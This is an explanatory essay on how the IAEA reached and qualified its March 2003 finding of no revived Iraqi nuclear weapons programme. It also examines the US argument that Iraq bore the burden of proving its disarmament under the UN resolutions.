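# Proving a negative: the evidentiary standard for declaring that a state has no nuclear weapons programme

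## What was Iraq required to show, and who was checking?

Declaring that a state has no nuclear weapons programme means making a claim about a whole country after searching only part of it. In the winter of 2002–2003, how much evidence such a declaration needs became part of the dispute over whether to go to war with Iraq. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the United Nations Security Council in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. The United States held that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed and had not done so. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks of the inspectors' report.

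The IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through a system of accounting, inspection and analysis called safeguards. Iraq had accepted safeguards as a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council also gave the agency the much wider task of finding and dismantling Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Mohamed ElBaradei was the agency's director general in 2003.

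A different body, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), was responsible for inspecting chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The United Nations' *UNMOVIC* fact sheet describes it as the successor to UNSCOM. Its chairman was the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. The two inspectorates shared a centre in Baghdad, and UNMOVIC supplied aircraft and vehicles to both, but they kept separate files and reported separately. Much of what the Council argued about in 2003, such as anthrax, nerve agent and missiles, was Blix's responsibility and had no bearing on ElBaradei's nuclear file.

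### What the resolutions demanded

After a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, of 3 April 1991, set the terms Iraq had to accept for a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, weapon-usable material, components, or any research, development or manufacturing facilities for them. Within fifteen days it had to submit a declaration of what it had and where. It had to surrender all weapon-usable material to the IAEA, admit inspectors, and let them destroy or remove whatever the resolution prohibited. The resolution set parallel requirements for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. A ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would stay in force until the Council agreed that Iraq had met all these requirements.

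Inspectors check a declaration for correctness, meaning that the listed items are where the state claims and in the amounts it gives, and for completeness, meaning that nothing has been left out. Iraq's first nuclear declaration, of 27 April 1991, covered 23 buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre, one uranium plant, and material that Iraq had already reported under safeguards. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of the agency's reports by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq omitted the plants where it was trying to enrich uranium to weapon grade with electromagnets and with centrifuges. It also omitted Al Atheer, the site for developing and producing the bomb. An inspector could therefore have confirmed every item in the declaration and learned almost nothing about the weapons programme. The agency calls what Iraq left out "undeclared activity", meaning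 nuclear work or material that a state had to report and did not. Inspectors tracked down the electromagnetic equipment that summer. While guards held them at the front gate of a military camp, inspectors photographed a convoy leaving by the back entrance, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

The Council responded on 15 August with *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which condemned the concealment and demanded full, final and complete disclosure, unrestricted access, and an end to the hiding, moving or destroying of equipment. Iraq also had to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry. This ban helped the inspectors, because almost any unexplained radioactivity is a lead in a country with no permitted nuclear industry. In October the Council approved plans for ongoing monitoring and verification in *Resolution 715 (1991)*. Under these plans, inspection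 and surveillance would continue after the main investigation, to catch what it had missed and to deter a restart. The United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology records that Iraq called the plans unlawful and said it was not ready to comply.

Inspections broke down in December 1998, and the Council took a year to agree on how to resume them. It adopted Resolution 1284 on 17 December 1999 by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The resolution created UNMOVIC and offered to suspend sanctions once Iraq had cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days. Both inspectorates were to list the key remaining disarmament tasks, and what Iraq had to do for each was to be "clearly defined and precise".

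The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* pointed out that the Council had voted without defining "key remaining disarmament tasks" or cooperation "in all respects", leaving both for later discussion, though the prospects for lifting sanctions depended on them. Several delegations made the same complaint in the debate, which the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) summarises. France called the criteria for suspending sanctions ambiguous. Russia considered the words "full cooperation" extremely dangerous, and welcomed a late change that let the inspectors base their assessment on "progress" in the tasks. China asked why Iraq would comply if it saw no prospect of sanctions ending. Iraq did not readmit the inspectors until November 2002, so drafting of the task list began late. The IAEA delivered its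 list to the Council on 20 March 2003, three days after its inspectors had left the country. In the Arms Control Association's summary, the nuclear items included describing improvements to industry over the past four years and explaining any purchases that could serve a weapons programme. These were requests for information, which Iraq could not have met by handing over hardware.

The last of the five resolutions, 1441, passed unanimously on 8 November 2002, and its text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The Council found Iraq in material breach of its obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had thirty days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete" declaration of all its weapons programmes, along with any nuclear, chemical or biological work that it described as civilian. False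 statements and omissions both counted towards a further breach, so the declaration now legally had to be complete as well as correct. Inspectors gained the right to enter any site immediately, including presidential compounds, and to interview anyone in private or abroad. The United States later relied on this resolution to argue that the burden of proof lay with Iraq.

### The nuclear file in December 1998

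The IAEA withdrew its inspectors on 16 December 1998, with American and British air strikes imminent. By then it believed it understood the old programme and had dismantled it. The IAEA (2003) recalled in its written report of 27 January that Iraq had come close to success in enriching uranium with electromagnets and in running its first centrifuges. Iraq had also made major progress on a weapon but still faced significant obstacles. The agency had found no indications that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material by its own processes. It had accounted for all the significant nuclear material and removed everything usable in a bomb. It saw no sign that Iraq retained any physical capability to produce weapon-usable material in amounts of practical significance.

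On that basis the agency held that there were no unresolved disarmament issues in the nuclear area, though it still had open questions. Because documents were missing, it could not tell how far Iraq had got with weapon design and centrifuges. It also did not know how much foreign help Iraq had received, and it lacked evidence that Iraq had abandoned the programme for good. In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei told the Council on 27 January 2003 that the questions about weapon design and centrifuges needed clarification but were not disarmament issues. The natural reading is that a disarmament issue concerns something that may still exist and would have to be destroyed, while a question concerns a gap in the agency's knowledge of the past. The agency could accept such gaps because it had designed its monitoring plan on the assumption that they existed.

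The Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, did not accept this. In May 1998 it listed missing weapon components and remaining uranium stocks among many issues it considered unresolved. The agency partly met this objection in a July 1998 report, excerpted by FAS. It warned that finding "no indication" of prohibited items was different from a statement of their "non-existence", and thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents, specimens of important components and possibly some unenriched uranium. The two therefore disagreed more about whether such remnants mattered once monitoring was in place than about what Iraq might still have.

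The monitoring stopped in December 1998. For the next four years the IAEA had only satellite images, its own archive and, under the ordinary safeguards agreement, a yearly check on the uranium it had left under seal. ElBaradei told the Council that the agency could not draw any conclusions from this evidence about Iraq's compliance after that date.

The gap changed the question the IAEA had to answer. Before 1998 its inspectors had asked what was left of a known programme, and they could check their findings against purchases, sites, staff and quantities of uranium, most of them on record somewhere. By 2002 the IAEA regarded the key outstanding issue as whether Iraq's claim that nothing material had changed since 1998 was accurate and complete. A revived programme might be in any building in the country, and it would not appear in any old inventory. UNMOVIC still had to work out what was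 left of the old chemical and biological programmes. Iraq said that it had destroyed chemical and biological stocks by itself in 1991, but the inspectors could not establish the quantities. The complaint that Iraq had never accounted for its weapons was therefore stronger for the chemical and biological programmes than for the nuclear one.

### Four claims in one

Speakers in 2002 and 2003 switched freely between four claims: that Iraq had no nuclear weapon, that it had no weapon-usable material, that it had no programme, and that it had no intention of acquiring a weapon. Inspectors can come much closer to proving some of these claims than others.

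A finished nuclear weapon would fit in a garage, and no team could search every garage, so inspectors look for the material needed to make one. A bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so a state that has never had either has no bomb. The agency's confidence that Iraq had not built one rested largely on evidence that Iraq had produced only a few grams of such material.

Inspection is strongest on weapon-usable material, at least if the state would have to make it at home. Inspectors can weigh declared stocks and compare them with the records. An enrichment plant needs buildings, power, uranium feed and specialised parts, and it may shed particles that sampling can pick up. A state that buys or steals material abroad needs no such plant. The IAEA said in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General*, which covers the period to 1 April 2003, that it needed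 assurance about Iraq's ability to build a device partly because smuggled material could otherwise go straight into one.

A programme consists of people, money, sites and purchases directed towards a weapon. Resolution 687 covered research as well as production, so a handful of designers in a dedicated office could have put Iraq in violation. Inspectors can visit factories, read procurement files and question former staff, but they can rule out a large effort far more confidently than a small one. ElBaradei hoped to provide "credible assurance", the agency's phrase for a positive finding of absence that is strong enough for states to rely on but never certain.

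In the preamble to Resolution 687, the Council said it needed to be assured of Iraq's peaceful intentions, but inspectors can only infer intentions from conduct. Iraq maintained that it had given up its programme in April 1991, yet it went on concealing documents and equipment until at least August 1995, which the IAEA called inconsistent with that claim. Even a government with peaceful intentions can later change its mind, and no declaration or inspection can exclude that. Ongoing monitoring is the practical substitute, because it gives a fair chance of noticing a restart whatever the government intends.

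### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to settle it. For example, a tenant moves out and wants her deposit back, but her landlord says she damaged the flat. If neither has any evidence, whoever bears the burden of proof loses, so she gets the money only if the burden is his. The standard of proof determines whether a few photographs on her phone are enough, or only an inventory that both of them signed.

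Suppose the tenant and landlord agree that the burden of proof is hers, and she produces photographs of every room. The landlord objects that none of them shows the floor under the wardrobe, and adds that it is for her to prove her case. He has raised the standard of proof, though he sounds as if he is defending the burden, which she never disputed. If he raises the standard far enough, no evidence she could have gathered will meet it, and he will keep the money simply because the burden was hers. Conversely, if she replies that he has not shown any damage, she shifts the burden back to him, though she sounds as if she is only commenting on the evidence.

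The resolutions on sanctions put the burden of proof on Iraq. Under Resolution 687, the export ban lasted until the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything asked of it. Under Resolution 1284, any suspension of sanctions lapsed unless the Council renewed it, and ended on the fifth working day after an adverse report unless the Council decided otherwise. Under both resolutions, sanctions would therefore continue or resume if the Council was deadlocked. According to a statement in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2003), Iraq also had to act first, by listing its banned weapons and then producing them for destruction.

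The standard of proof was unclear. Resolution 1284 called for precise tasks, but these arrived too late to use, and Resolution 1441 demanded a complete declaration without saying what would show that it was complete. Iraq had the burden of satisfying the Council before it could trade freely, but that burden did not automatically carry over to a decision to go to war. An American official who said that Iraq had not proved its disarmament and an inspector who said that he had found no sign of a revived programme could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about the burden, the standard, or both.

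### From Resolution 1441 to the withdrawal

These dates come from the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*, the United Nations (2003) record of the Council's 7 March meeting, and the IAEA's reports.

- **8 November 2002:** The Security Council adopts Resolution 1441.
- **13 November:** Iraq accepts it by letter.
- **27 November:** The IAEA and UNMOVIC resume inspections.
- **7 December:** Iraq submits its declaration. The nuclear part fills seven volumes.
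- **19 December:** The inspectors tell the Council that the declaration contains little new information.
- **16 January 2003:** UNMOVIC finds empty chemical munitions. In a private home in Iraq, inspectors find some 2,000 pages of documents, most of them about lasers and uranium enrichment.
- **27 January:** Both inspectorates report to the Council. ElBaradei asks for a few more months.
- **14 February:** Both report again. Iraq issues a decree that forbids individuals and companies to produce or import weapons of mass destruction.
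- **21 February:** UNMOVIC orders Iraq to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles, whose range exceeds the limit.
- **7 March:** ElBaradei reports no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme.
- **17 March:** The IAEA withdraws its staff after a warning of imminent military action.

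## What did the IAEA say in March 2003, and what did it rest on?

Near the end of his report to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, ElBaradei gave his main finding that, after three months of intrusive inspections, the IAEA had "to date found no evidence or plausible indication" of the "revival" of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Almost every phrase in that wording limits the claim, which is narrower than a statement that Iraq had no such programme.

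### The sentence, phrase by phrase

ElBaradei used the word "found" to report the result of a search, and anyone with access to the inspectors' files could have checked that result. Finding nothing was evidence that Iraq had no programme, but how strong that evidence was depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a programme if one existed.

ElBaradei reported neither "evidence" nor "plausible indication" of a revived programme. He defined neither term, but in his usage an indication is weaker than evidence, something like a purchase order or a tip that gives an inspector a reason to look. The agency had plenty of indications in early 2003. Governments had pointed to aluminium tubes, magnets and a reported uranium deal with Niger, so he could hardly have told the Council that there were none. The word "plausible" reflects his inspectors' judgement, after following up these leads, that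 none of them still suggested a revived programme. A critic who accepted every fact in the report could still have disputed that judgement.

The words "to date" limited the finding to what inspectors had seen by 7 March. They were still reviewing procurement records and the magnets, and ElBaradei said they would keep investigating even the matters he had just reported on.

The word "revival" presupposes the agency's conclusion that it had dismantled the old programme by December 1998. Documents or components kept from before 1991 would not count as a revival, nor, strictly, would any part of the old programme that had continued without inspectors finding it. The word also excludes failed attempts. Early in the report, ElBaradei described the central question as whether Iraq had "revived or attempted to revive" the programme, but his closing sentence covers only revival. He addressed attempts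 item by item, saying there was no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, or tubes or magnets for centrifuges.

His finding about places was limited too, covering only sites that inspectors had visited. He reported no indication of resumed nuclear activities in the buildings that satellite images showed as new or rebuilt since 1998, and no indication of prohibited nuclear activities "at any inspected sites".

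### How the wording changed

ElBaradei had been reporting to the Council since December. His findings and his forecasts both shifted as the inspections went on.

| Source and date | Inspections so far | Finding | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 9 January | 109 at 88 locations | No evidence of ongoing prohibited nuclear activities, with some laboratory results outstanding | Credible assurance as early as possible |
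| IAEA, 27 January | 139 at 106 locations | No evidence that Iraq has revived its programme | Credible assurance within the next few months |
| IAEA, 14 February | 177 at 125 locations | No evidence of ongoing prohibited nuclear activities, with several issues unresolved | No date |
| IAEA, 7 March | 218 at 141 sites | No evidence or plausible indication of a revived programme | An "objective and thorough assessment" in the near future |
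| IAEA, April report | 237 at some 148 locations | The same as on 7 March, now as of 17 March | Credible assurance would have taken two to three more months |

On 27 January, ElBaradei expected to give credible assurance "barring exceptional circumstances" and only if Iraq kept up what he called proactive cooperation. By this he meant that Iraq should volunteer documents, people and other evidence, where so far it had mostly responded to requests. In its written report of the same day, *Iraq* (2003), the IAEA told the Council that it needed to do more before it could give credible assurance, even though its inspectors had visited every site that they or any government had identified as significant and had found no evidence of prohibited activity at any of them.

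On 14 February ElBaradei said the agency's experience showed that it could assess the presence or absence of a weapons programme "even without the full co-operation of the inspected state", particularly with an intrusive system. He said Iraq's cooperation would speed up the work and, more importantly, that the agency needed it to reach the "high degree of assurance" that the Council required because of Iraq's record.

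The history of the 1990s gives his claim some support. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), writing as head of the agency's Iraq office, recounts that inspectors had broadly uncovered the extent of the secret programme well before Iraq made its fuller declarations in 1995. They had also destroyed the weapons centre at Al Atheer while Iraq still denied its purpose. But Baute also says that an accurate estimate depends partly on the inspected state fulfilling the inspectors' requests. He credits much of the agency's eventual confidence that it had the whole picture to the documents and access to staff that Iraq provided after August 1995.

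The words "plausible indication" were new on 7 March. In January the agency could not yet draw any conclusion about the alleged uranium imports, and it was still checking whether Iraq could have meant to modify the tubes for use in centrifuges. ElBaradei could say then that he had no evidence of a revival, but it would have been difficult to add that he had no plausible indication of one. By March his inspectors had reached conclusions about both the imports and the tubes.

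On the same day he promised an "assessment" of Iraq's capabilities in place of "credible assurance". Unlike an assurance, which is a finding of absence, an assessment can turn out either way. Little can be inferred from the change, though, because the agency went back to "credible assurance" in April.

### Where the inspectors looked

Between 27 November 2002 and 17 March 2003, the inspection teams, which averaged 14 inspectors and other experts, entered more than 1,600 buildings. They gave no advance notice for the vast majority of their inspections. According to the IAEA's April 2003 report, Iraq let them into every facility they asked to see, without conditions or delay, and 27 of the locations were new to them.

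The inspectors began with the facilities of the old programme, most of which bombing or earlier inspectors had destroyed, and returned to several dozen plants that the agency had considered capable of supporting a restart. They then visited sites where satellite images showed new construction, including eight where governments suspected nuclear work, and several large industrial plants that no inspector had ever visited. They found no sign of nuclear activity at any of them. At most sites, equipment and laboratories had decayed so badly that a restart would have required substantial renovation. Such decay, unlike an empty building, is evidence about what Iraq was able to do anywhere, including in places the inspectors did not reach.

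The inspectors chose nearly all these places because of the old programme, a satellite image or a tip. They would have missed a new workshop in an unremarkable building unless someone had reported it, and usable tips were scarce. Governments did not begin to supply information that inspectors could act on until January. They supplied more towards the end, but the agency still described the amount as limited.

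Sampling made the inspectors somewhat less dependent on tips. In December they surveyed Iraq's main watercourses and took 91 samples of water, sediment, sludge, plants and similar material. They took another 85 samples around the country, including "swipes", which are wiped across surfaces to collect particles for laboratory analysis. The river survey detected radioisotopes from Iraq's permitted medical work, which was evidence that the survey worked. It could still have missed a small enrichment workshop far from any river.

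Air sampling was more limited. The agency had run four samplers in 1998. It took them out of Iraq for refurbishing in December 2002 and had three back by mid-February, so it had only weeks of new data when it left. The agency also carried out 125 surveys over 75 days using a vehicle with radiation detectors, which drove about 8,000 kilometres. The surveys covered garrisons, weapons factories, truck parks and residential areas, and 42 were at places the agency had never visited.

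Inspectors also searched purchasing records for signs of a nuclear programme. Teams that included customs investigators and computer forensic specialists copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data at trading companies and factory purchasing departments. They were still analysing this material in April. Since May 2002, the agency had also reviewed 9,965 communications about contracts for legal exports to Iraq, and had found prohibited items in nine. That review covered only goods that governments had submitted for approval, so it would not have detected smuggled goods.

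In December, IAEA inspectors counted, weighed and measured the sealed uranium stock that remained near Tuwaitha and found no discrepancies. Iraq also supplied new details about a former uranium-processing plant at Al Jesira. The agency used them to revise its estimate of how much material was left in the equipment, which reduced the amount it could not account for. Twelve years later, inspectors were still narrowing the margin of error in the accounts for the old programme.

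Interviews were the weakest part of the search. Iraq eventually named 430 key technical staff from the old programme, and inspectors spoke to many people at their workplaces. Resolution 1441 entitled the inspectors to private interviews, but these were slow to come. The agency interviewed 17 people it had selected, at locations it had chosen. At first they refused to talk without an Iraqi observer in the room. Later they agreed to come alone but insisted on taping the conversation and keeping the tape. Only two agreed to a private interview with no recording, both within the ten days before 7 March. The agency interviewed no Iraqi residents abroad, though it did speak to three exiles.

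The recorded interviews proved little about whether a programme existed, because a scientist who expects his government to hear the tape will probably deny it either way. Still, the agency said that most of the 17 had helped it significantly to understand Iraq's current capabilities, and it could check what people said about jobs, colleagues and equipment against other sources. From a staff list and interviews, it concluded that fewer than a third of the former centrifuge group still worked at the group's successor company. A revived centrifuge programme would have had to operate without most of that group or bring them back together unnoticed.

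### Degrees of confidence

The agency was more certain of some findings than others, and its wording mostly reflected this. It was most definite about documents, passed on by several governments, that seemed to record an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. Inspectors compared their form, format, contents and signatures with correspondence from Niger's government. ElBaradei reported on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic" and that the specific allegations were unfounded, and outside experts agreed. Four days later, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted his conclusion and recalled that the United States had expressed concern about the documents' veracity when it provided them in February. The IAEA called the documents forged in its April report.

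The agency could be so definite because its claim was about documents that its experts had in front of them. It was much more careful about Iraq. The forgery removed a reason to believe in the deal, but in April the agency warned that nobody could infer from it that Iraq had never tried to import uranium, and said that it would go on investigating.

ElBaradei stated his conclusion about the aluminium tubes as a likelihood. Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of high-strength tubes, 81 millimetres in diameter. Such tubes can be used in centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a fast cylindrical rotor. Iraq maintained that it wanted them to make copies of an imported artillery rocket. In January the agency said only that the tubes appeared consistent with rockets and were not directly suitable for centrifuges, although Iraq could modify them. In February it was still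 asking why rockets would need such tight tolerances (small permitted deviations from the specified dimensions).

Iraq answered with design documents, procurement records, committee minutes and samples. Inspectors used these and interviews to reconstruct how the specification had come about. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their first copies performed poorly, the project made little progress for long periods, and successive committees changed the specification. According to the January report, Iraq said it needed more tubes because it had imported 160,000 in 1988 and 1989 without a protective surface treatment, and bad storage and weather had ruined all but about 20,000.

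ElBaradei concluded on 7 March that Iraq's attempts to buy the tubes were "not likely" to have been related to centrifuges. He also judged it "highly unlikely" that Iraq could have managed the considerable redesign needed to use the tubes in a revived programme. His conclusion therefore rested on both Iraqi paperwork about rockets and an engineering argument. The engineering argument depended more on what inspectors and centrifuge specialists knew of Iraqi industry, so someone who distrusted the paperwork could still accept it. Trying to buy tubes for rockets still violated Resolution 687, which also banned the supply of conventional arms components to Iraq.

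The question of the magnets was less settled. A centrifuge can use a strong permanent magnet as part of the bearing that holds its rotor. Iraq had declared magnets of twelve designs, and inspectors traced those it had already acquired to missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. Specialists verified that none of the declared magnets could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. This check covered only the magnets Iraq had listed and could not by itself show that the list was complete.

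Iraq had also signed a contract in June 2001 for a magnet production line. The agency's experts thought domestic production economically reasonable, and Iraqi documents and staff indicated that the contract would not go ahead. But ElBaradei thought it likely that Iraq had the expertise to make magnets suitable for centrifuges. He told the Council that there was no indication "to date" that Iraq had imported magnets for centrifuges, and that the review continued. By April the agency had verified that Iraq had not become able to produce such magnets, but the agency was still making enquiries with foreign manufacturers.

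In his closing summary of 7 March, ElBaradei used "no indication" for uranium imports, tubes and magnets alike. He noted there that the magnet review was unfinished, but the agency's more precise verdict on the purpose of the tubes, "not likely", appeared only in the body of the report.

Inspectors also had one real discovery to assess, the laser documents found in a private home. By 14 February they had concluded that the documents were a scientist's personal files and described only activities and sites the inspectors already knew about. In April they added that the papers contained no evidence of renewed laser enrichment research after 1991. The find counted against Iraq's record-keeping because it showed that relevant documents were still in private hands, but it did not suggest that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

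The agency was most tentative about weapon design and assembly. It had found no sign of such work after 1991, but said in April that it would have needed more time to draw a "definitive conclusion". Even with more time, it would have remained less confident about weapon work than about factories and uranium stocks. In the work programme that it sent to the Council in March, the IAEA (2003) said that verification could not give "absolute guarantees" about the absence of small-scale activities, such as simulations on personal computers or laboratory work by a few scientists. It added that detecting a direct purchase of weapon-usable material would be a severe technical challenge, and that the world would have to rely heavily on international controls.

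### Thirty-two tonnes of explosive

The agency had a different difficulty with HMX, a high explosive. Iraq's bomb design relied on implosion, in which explosive charges squeeze the nuclear core from all sides, and HMX is suitable for such charges. It also has ordinary military and industrial uses, so the agency had sealed Iraq's stock. The sealed stock was 228 tonnes in December 1998.

When inspectors returned, Iraq declared that it had moved 32 tonnes of this, about a seventh. It said it had blended the explosive with sulphur to make 45.6 tonnes of industrial explosive and supplied the mixture mainly to cement plants for quarrying. Iraq also reported that munitions factories had used 46 kilograms for research and development.

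Inspectors verified the remaining stock of about 196 tonnes of the explosive HMX and sealed it again. They used records to trace the rest from removal to final use, and inspected the places where Iraq said it had used it. Soil and swipe samples confirmed that HMX had been present at Iraq's declared storage sites. These findings agreed with Iraq's account, and the agency had no indication of any other use.

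But inspectors cannot weigh explosive that has already been detonated. Traces of HMX in the soil show that the material was there at some point, but not whether a plant received ten tonnes or one. The only records of the amounts came from Iraqi officials and plants. ElBaradei therefore told the Council in February that the agency had no technical method of verifying the declared use "quantitatively", and that it might never reach a final conclusion. The gap was of some importance because weapon experiments need far less than 32 tonnes, and a small diversion could have gone unnoticed in the quarrying figures.

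In February the agency planned to look at Iraqi mining practices and interview people who had worked on explosives. These steps might have made Iraq's account more or less believable, but they could not have recovered the missing measurement. Further inspection could strengthen the interim finding of "no indication" for the magnets and weapon work, but for the HMX it was probably the best finding the agency could ever give.

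### The assessment that the agency did not finish

In its April report, the agency repeated its wording of 7 March but explicitly warned against reading too much into it. It wrote that its failure to find evidence "does not mean" that it had completed its investigation of whether Iraq had tried to revive its programme between 1998 and 2002. A full review would have required more work on the assets Iraq would need for a programme and on every possible process of weapon development.

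The agency expected that, with active Iraqi cooperation and no unforeseen circumstances, it could have given credible assurance within two to three months. Counted from the withdrawal on 17 March, that would have been between mid-May and mid-June, roughly six months after inspections resumed. Even then, the agency said, its assurance "would have had a degree of uncertainty", so it planned to move straight to reinforced monitoring, partly to deter a restart. ElBaradei had told the Council on 7 March that inspectors would keep evaluating Iraq's capabilities however credible the coming assessment was.

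The agency gave three reasons for not declaring that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme. It had not finished its work, which more time would have resolved. Even after it finished, some uncertainty would have remained, and a finding about the past would not have settled what Iraq did next.

Others soon overstated the finding. In February 2004 *Newsweek* praised ElBaradei's pre-war report in a passage that the agency reprinted beside Baute's article. The magazine wrote that he had said the evidence suggested Iraq no longer had a centrifuge programme. That may well have been true, but ElBaradei had told the Council only that the agency had found no indication that Iraq had sought tubes or magnets for centrifuges, and that it would keep investigating both.

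The IAEA (2003) kept to its wording in October 2003, when it told the Council that analysis since the withdrawal, including some enquiries outside Iraq, had revealed no evidence of a revival. It added that it still wanted to complete its assessment of the years from 1998 to 2002. In June 2004 Baute wrote that nothing discovered since the war contradicted the agency's view, but that nobody should draw conclusions until his team had been able to finish.

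By then, the agency's chances of finishing its work were getting worse. In an April 2004 letter, circulated as the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 13 April 2004 from the Secretary-General* (2004), ElBaradei reported that satellite images showed equipment and entire buildings missing from sites the agency used to monitor. He could not tell whether looters or official clearance work had removed them. Either way, the agency was losing track of the capabilities it would have had to assess.

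The UN Security Council ended the agency's Iraq mandate on 29 June 2007 with *Resolution 1762 (2007)*. According to UN News' *Iraq*, the agency's representative, Gustavo Zlauvinen, repeated to the Council that the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme. He said it could have produced a detailed assessment within months of March 2003, but had not been able to carry out its mandate since its inspectors left.

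## Why did the United States say that Iraq had to prove its disarmament?

For three months before ElBaradei's report of 7 March 2003, American officials had argued that inspectors could not clear Iraq by finding nothing. The US secretary of defence, Rumsfeld (2002), in *DoD New Briefing*, told reporters on 3 December that Iraq bore the burden of proving that it was disarming, and that neither the United Nations nor its inspectors had to prove that it had weapons. When a reporter suggested that the inspectors might clear Iraq, Rumsfeld answered that they were in no position to do so. He said Iraq had to clear itself by stating honestly what it had and where, and asking the inspectors to destroy it.

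### The American argument

The White House's *What Does Disarmament Look Like?* (January 2003) gives the fullest account of the behaviour Washington wanted to see. According to the White House, a government that has really decided to disarm takes the decision at the highest level, puts national bodies in charge of carrying it out, and cooperates openly with outside inspectors. It named South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan as examples, and held that the true measure of cooperation is "to answer questions without being asked". It treated the inspections as a test of whether Saddam Hussein's government had made a "strategic decision" to give up its weapons. This test concerned Iraq's intentions, while ElBaradei was assessing whether Iraq had a programme.

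Rumsfeld's deputy, Wolfowitz, made the case at length in New York on 23 January 2003 (*Wolfowitz Speech on Iraq Disarmament*). He thought that inspectors could do a great deal to confirm disarmament by a willing government but very little against an unwilling one. A few hundred people could not search every hiding place in a country the size of France, he argued, even if nobody was moving anything. He compared the inspectors to an auditor who finds a discrepancy in the books. The institution under audit has to explain the gap, and the auditor does not have to prove where the embezzler put the money.

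In *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council*, delivered on 5 February, Secretary of State Powell (2003) said that the Council had placed the burden on Iraq. "Inspectors are inspectors; they are not detectives," he told its members.

The United States argued that Iraq had to prove its disarmament because the Council had ordered it to declare everything and cooperate actively. It also argued that nobody could take Iraq's word, since Iraq had hidden equipment and documents before, and that inspectors could not search the whole country against the government's will. In the US view, only Iraq could supply the missing evidence, and it should bear the consequences if it failed to.

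This argument is strong because Iraq knew what it had, controlled the sites and the witnesses, and could destroy evidence. If other governments had been entitled to act only after an inspector found a weapon, Iraq would have gained by hiding any it had.

It also explains why ElBaradei's request for a few more months did little to persuade American officials. Extra months let inspectors search more sites and documents, but they add little to a test of willingness, because a government that means to cooperate can show it within weeks. Wolfowitz cited David Kay, a former chief inspector, as saying that confirming a country's voluntary disarmament should not take months or years. Powell told the Council that the issue was how much longer it would put up with Iraq's non-compliance, and that more time would only let Iraq go on frustrating the inspectors.

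### Paragraphs 3 and 4 of Resolution 1441

The argument's legal basis was Resolution 1441. Paragraph 3 demanded the full declaration. Paragraph 4, as Powell paraphrased it, said that false statements and omissions in the declaration, and a failure to comply and cooperate fully, would constitute a further material breach. He said the Council had written paragraph 4 this way to give Iraq an early test, and that Iraq had failed it.

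Neither paragraph mentions a burden of proof. American officials inferred one from Iraq's duty to declare. The inference is natural but incomplete, because a declaration can omit only something that exists or once existed. Anyone who accused Iraq of an omission therefore still had to show that the omitted item existed or had existed.

For chemical and biological weapons, the White House could cite the accounts of UNSCOM, the UN commission that UNMOVIC had replaced. The White House's list of omissions from Iraq's declaration had only one line on nuclear weapons, which said that the declaration ignored Iraq's efforts to procure uranium from abroad. That claim lost much of its support when the IAEA rejected the Niger documents on 7 March.

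Powell's case was stronger on the duty to cooperate, because Iraq could breach that duty without having any hidden weapons. He complained on 5 February that Iraq had refused to let U-2 reconnaissance aircraft fly for the inspectors and allowed interviews only in the presence of an official. It had also named about 500 weapons scientists, whereas UNSCOM had once listed some 3,500. ElBaradei's reports support the complaint about interviews, though he also reported that Iraq had opened every site his inspectors asked to see.

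American officials could therefore argue that Iraq had breached the resolution without showing that it had a nuclear programme. Inferring a programme from the breach required the further assumption that a government obstructs inspectors because it has weapons to hide. In January Rumsfeld even suggested that the inspectors' failure to find anything could be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating.

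The resolution also left room for argument about who would decide. Under paragraph 4, the Council would assess any breach, but Rumsfeld maintained that a member state could act without everyone else's agreement. He acknowledged that the text contained "calculated ambiguities", which diplomats had negotiated so that every member could vote for it. He expected five lawyers to interpret it in five different ways.

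### Iraq's record of concealment

Iraq's past conduct gave the Americans good reason to distrust it. Wolfowitz recalled the enrichment equipment that Iraq had moved out of the back of a base in 1991, and added that Iraq had revised its first nuclear declaration four times within fourteen months. Iraq had also repeatedly changed its account of the nerve agent VX. It first denied making any. When soil samples contradicted this, it admitted to making no more than 200 litres. After inspectors showed that it had made far more, it denied having put any into weapons. Wolfowitz, who took this history from UNSCOM's former chairman Richard Butler, said that the last claim was also false.

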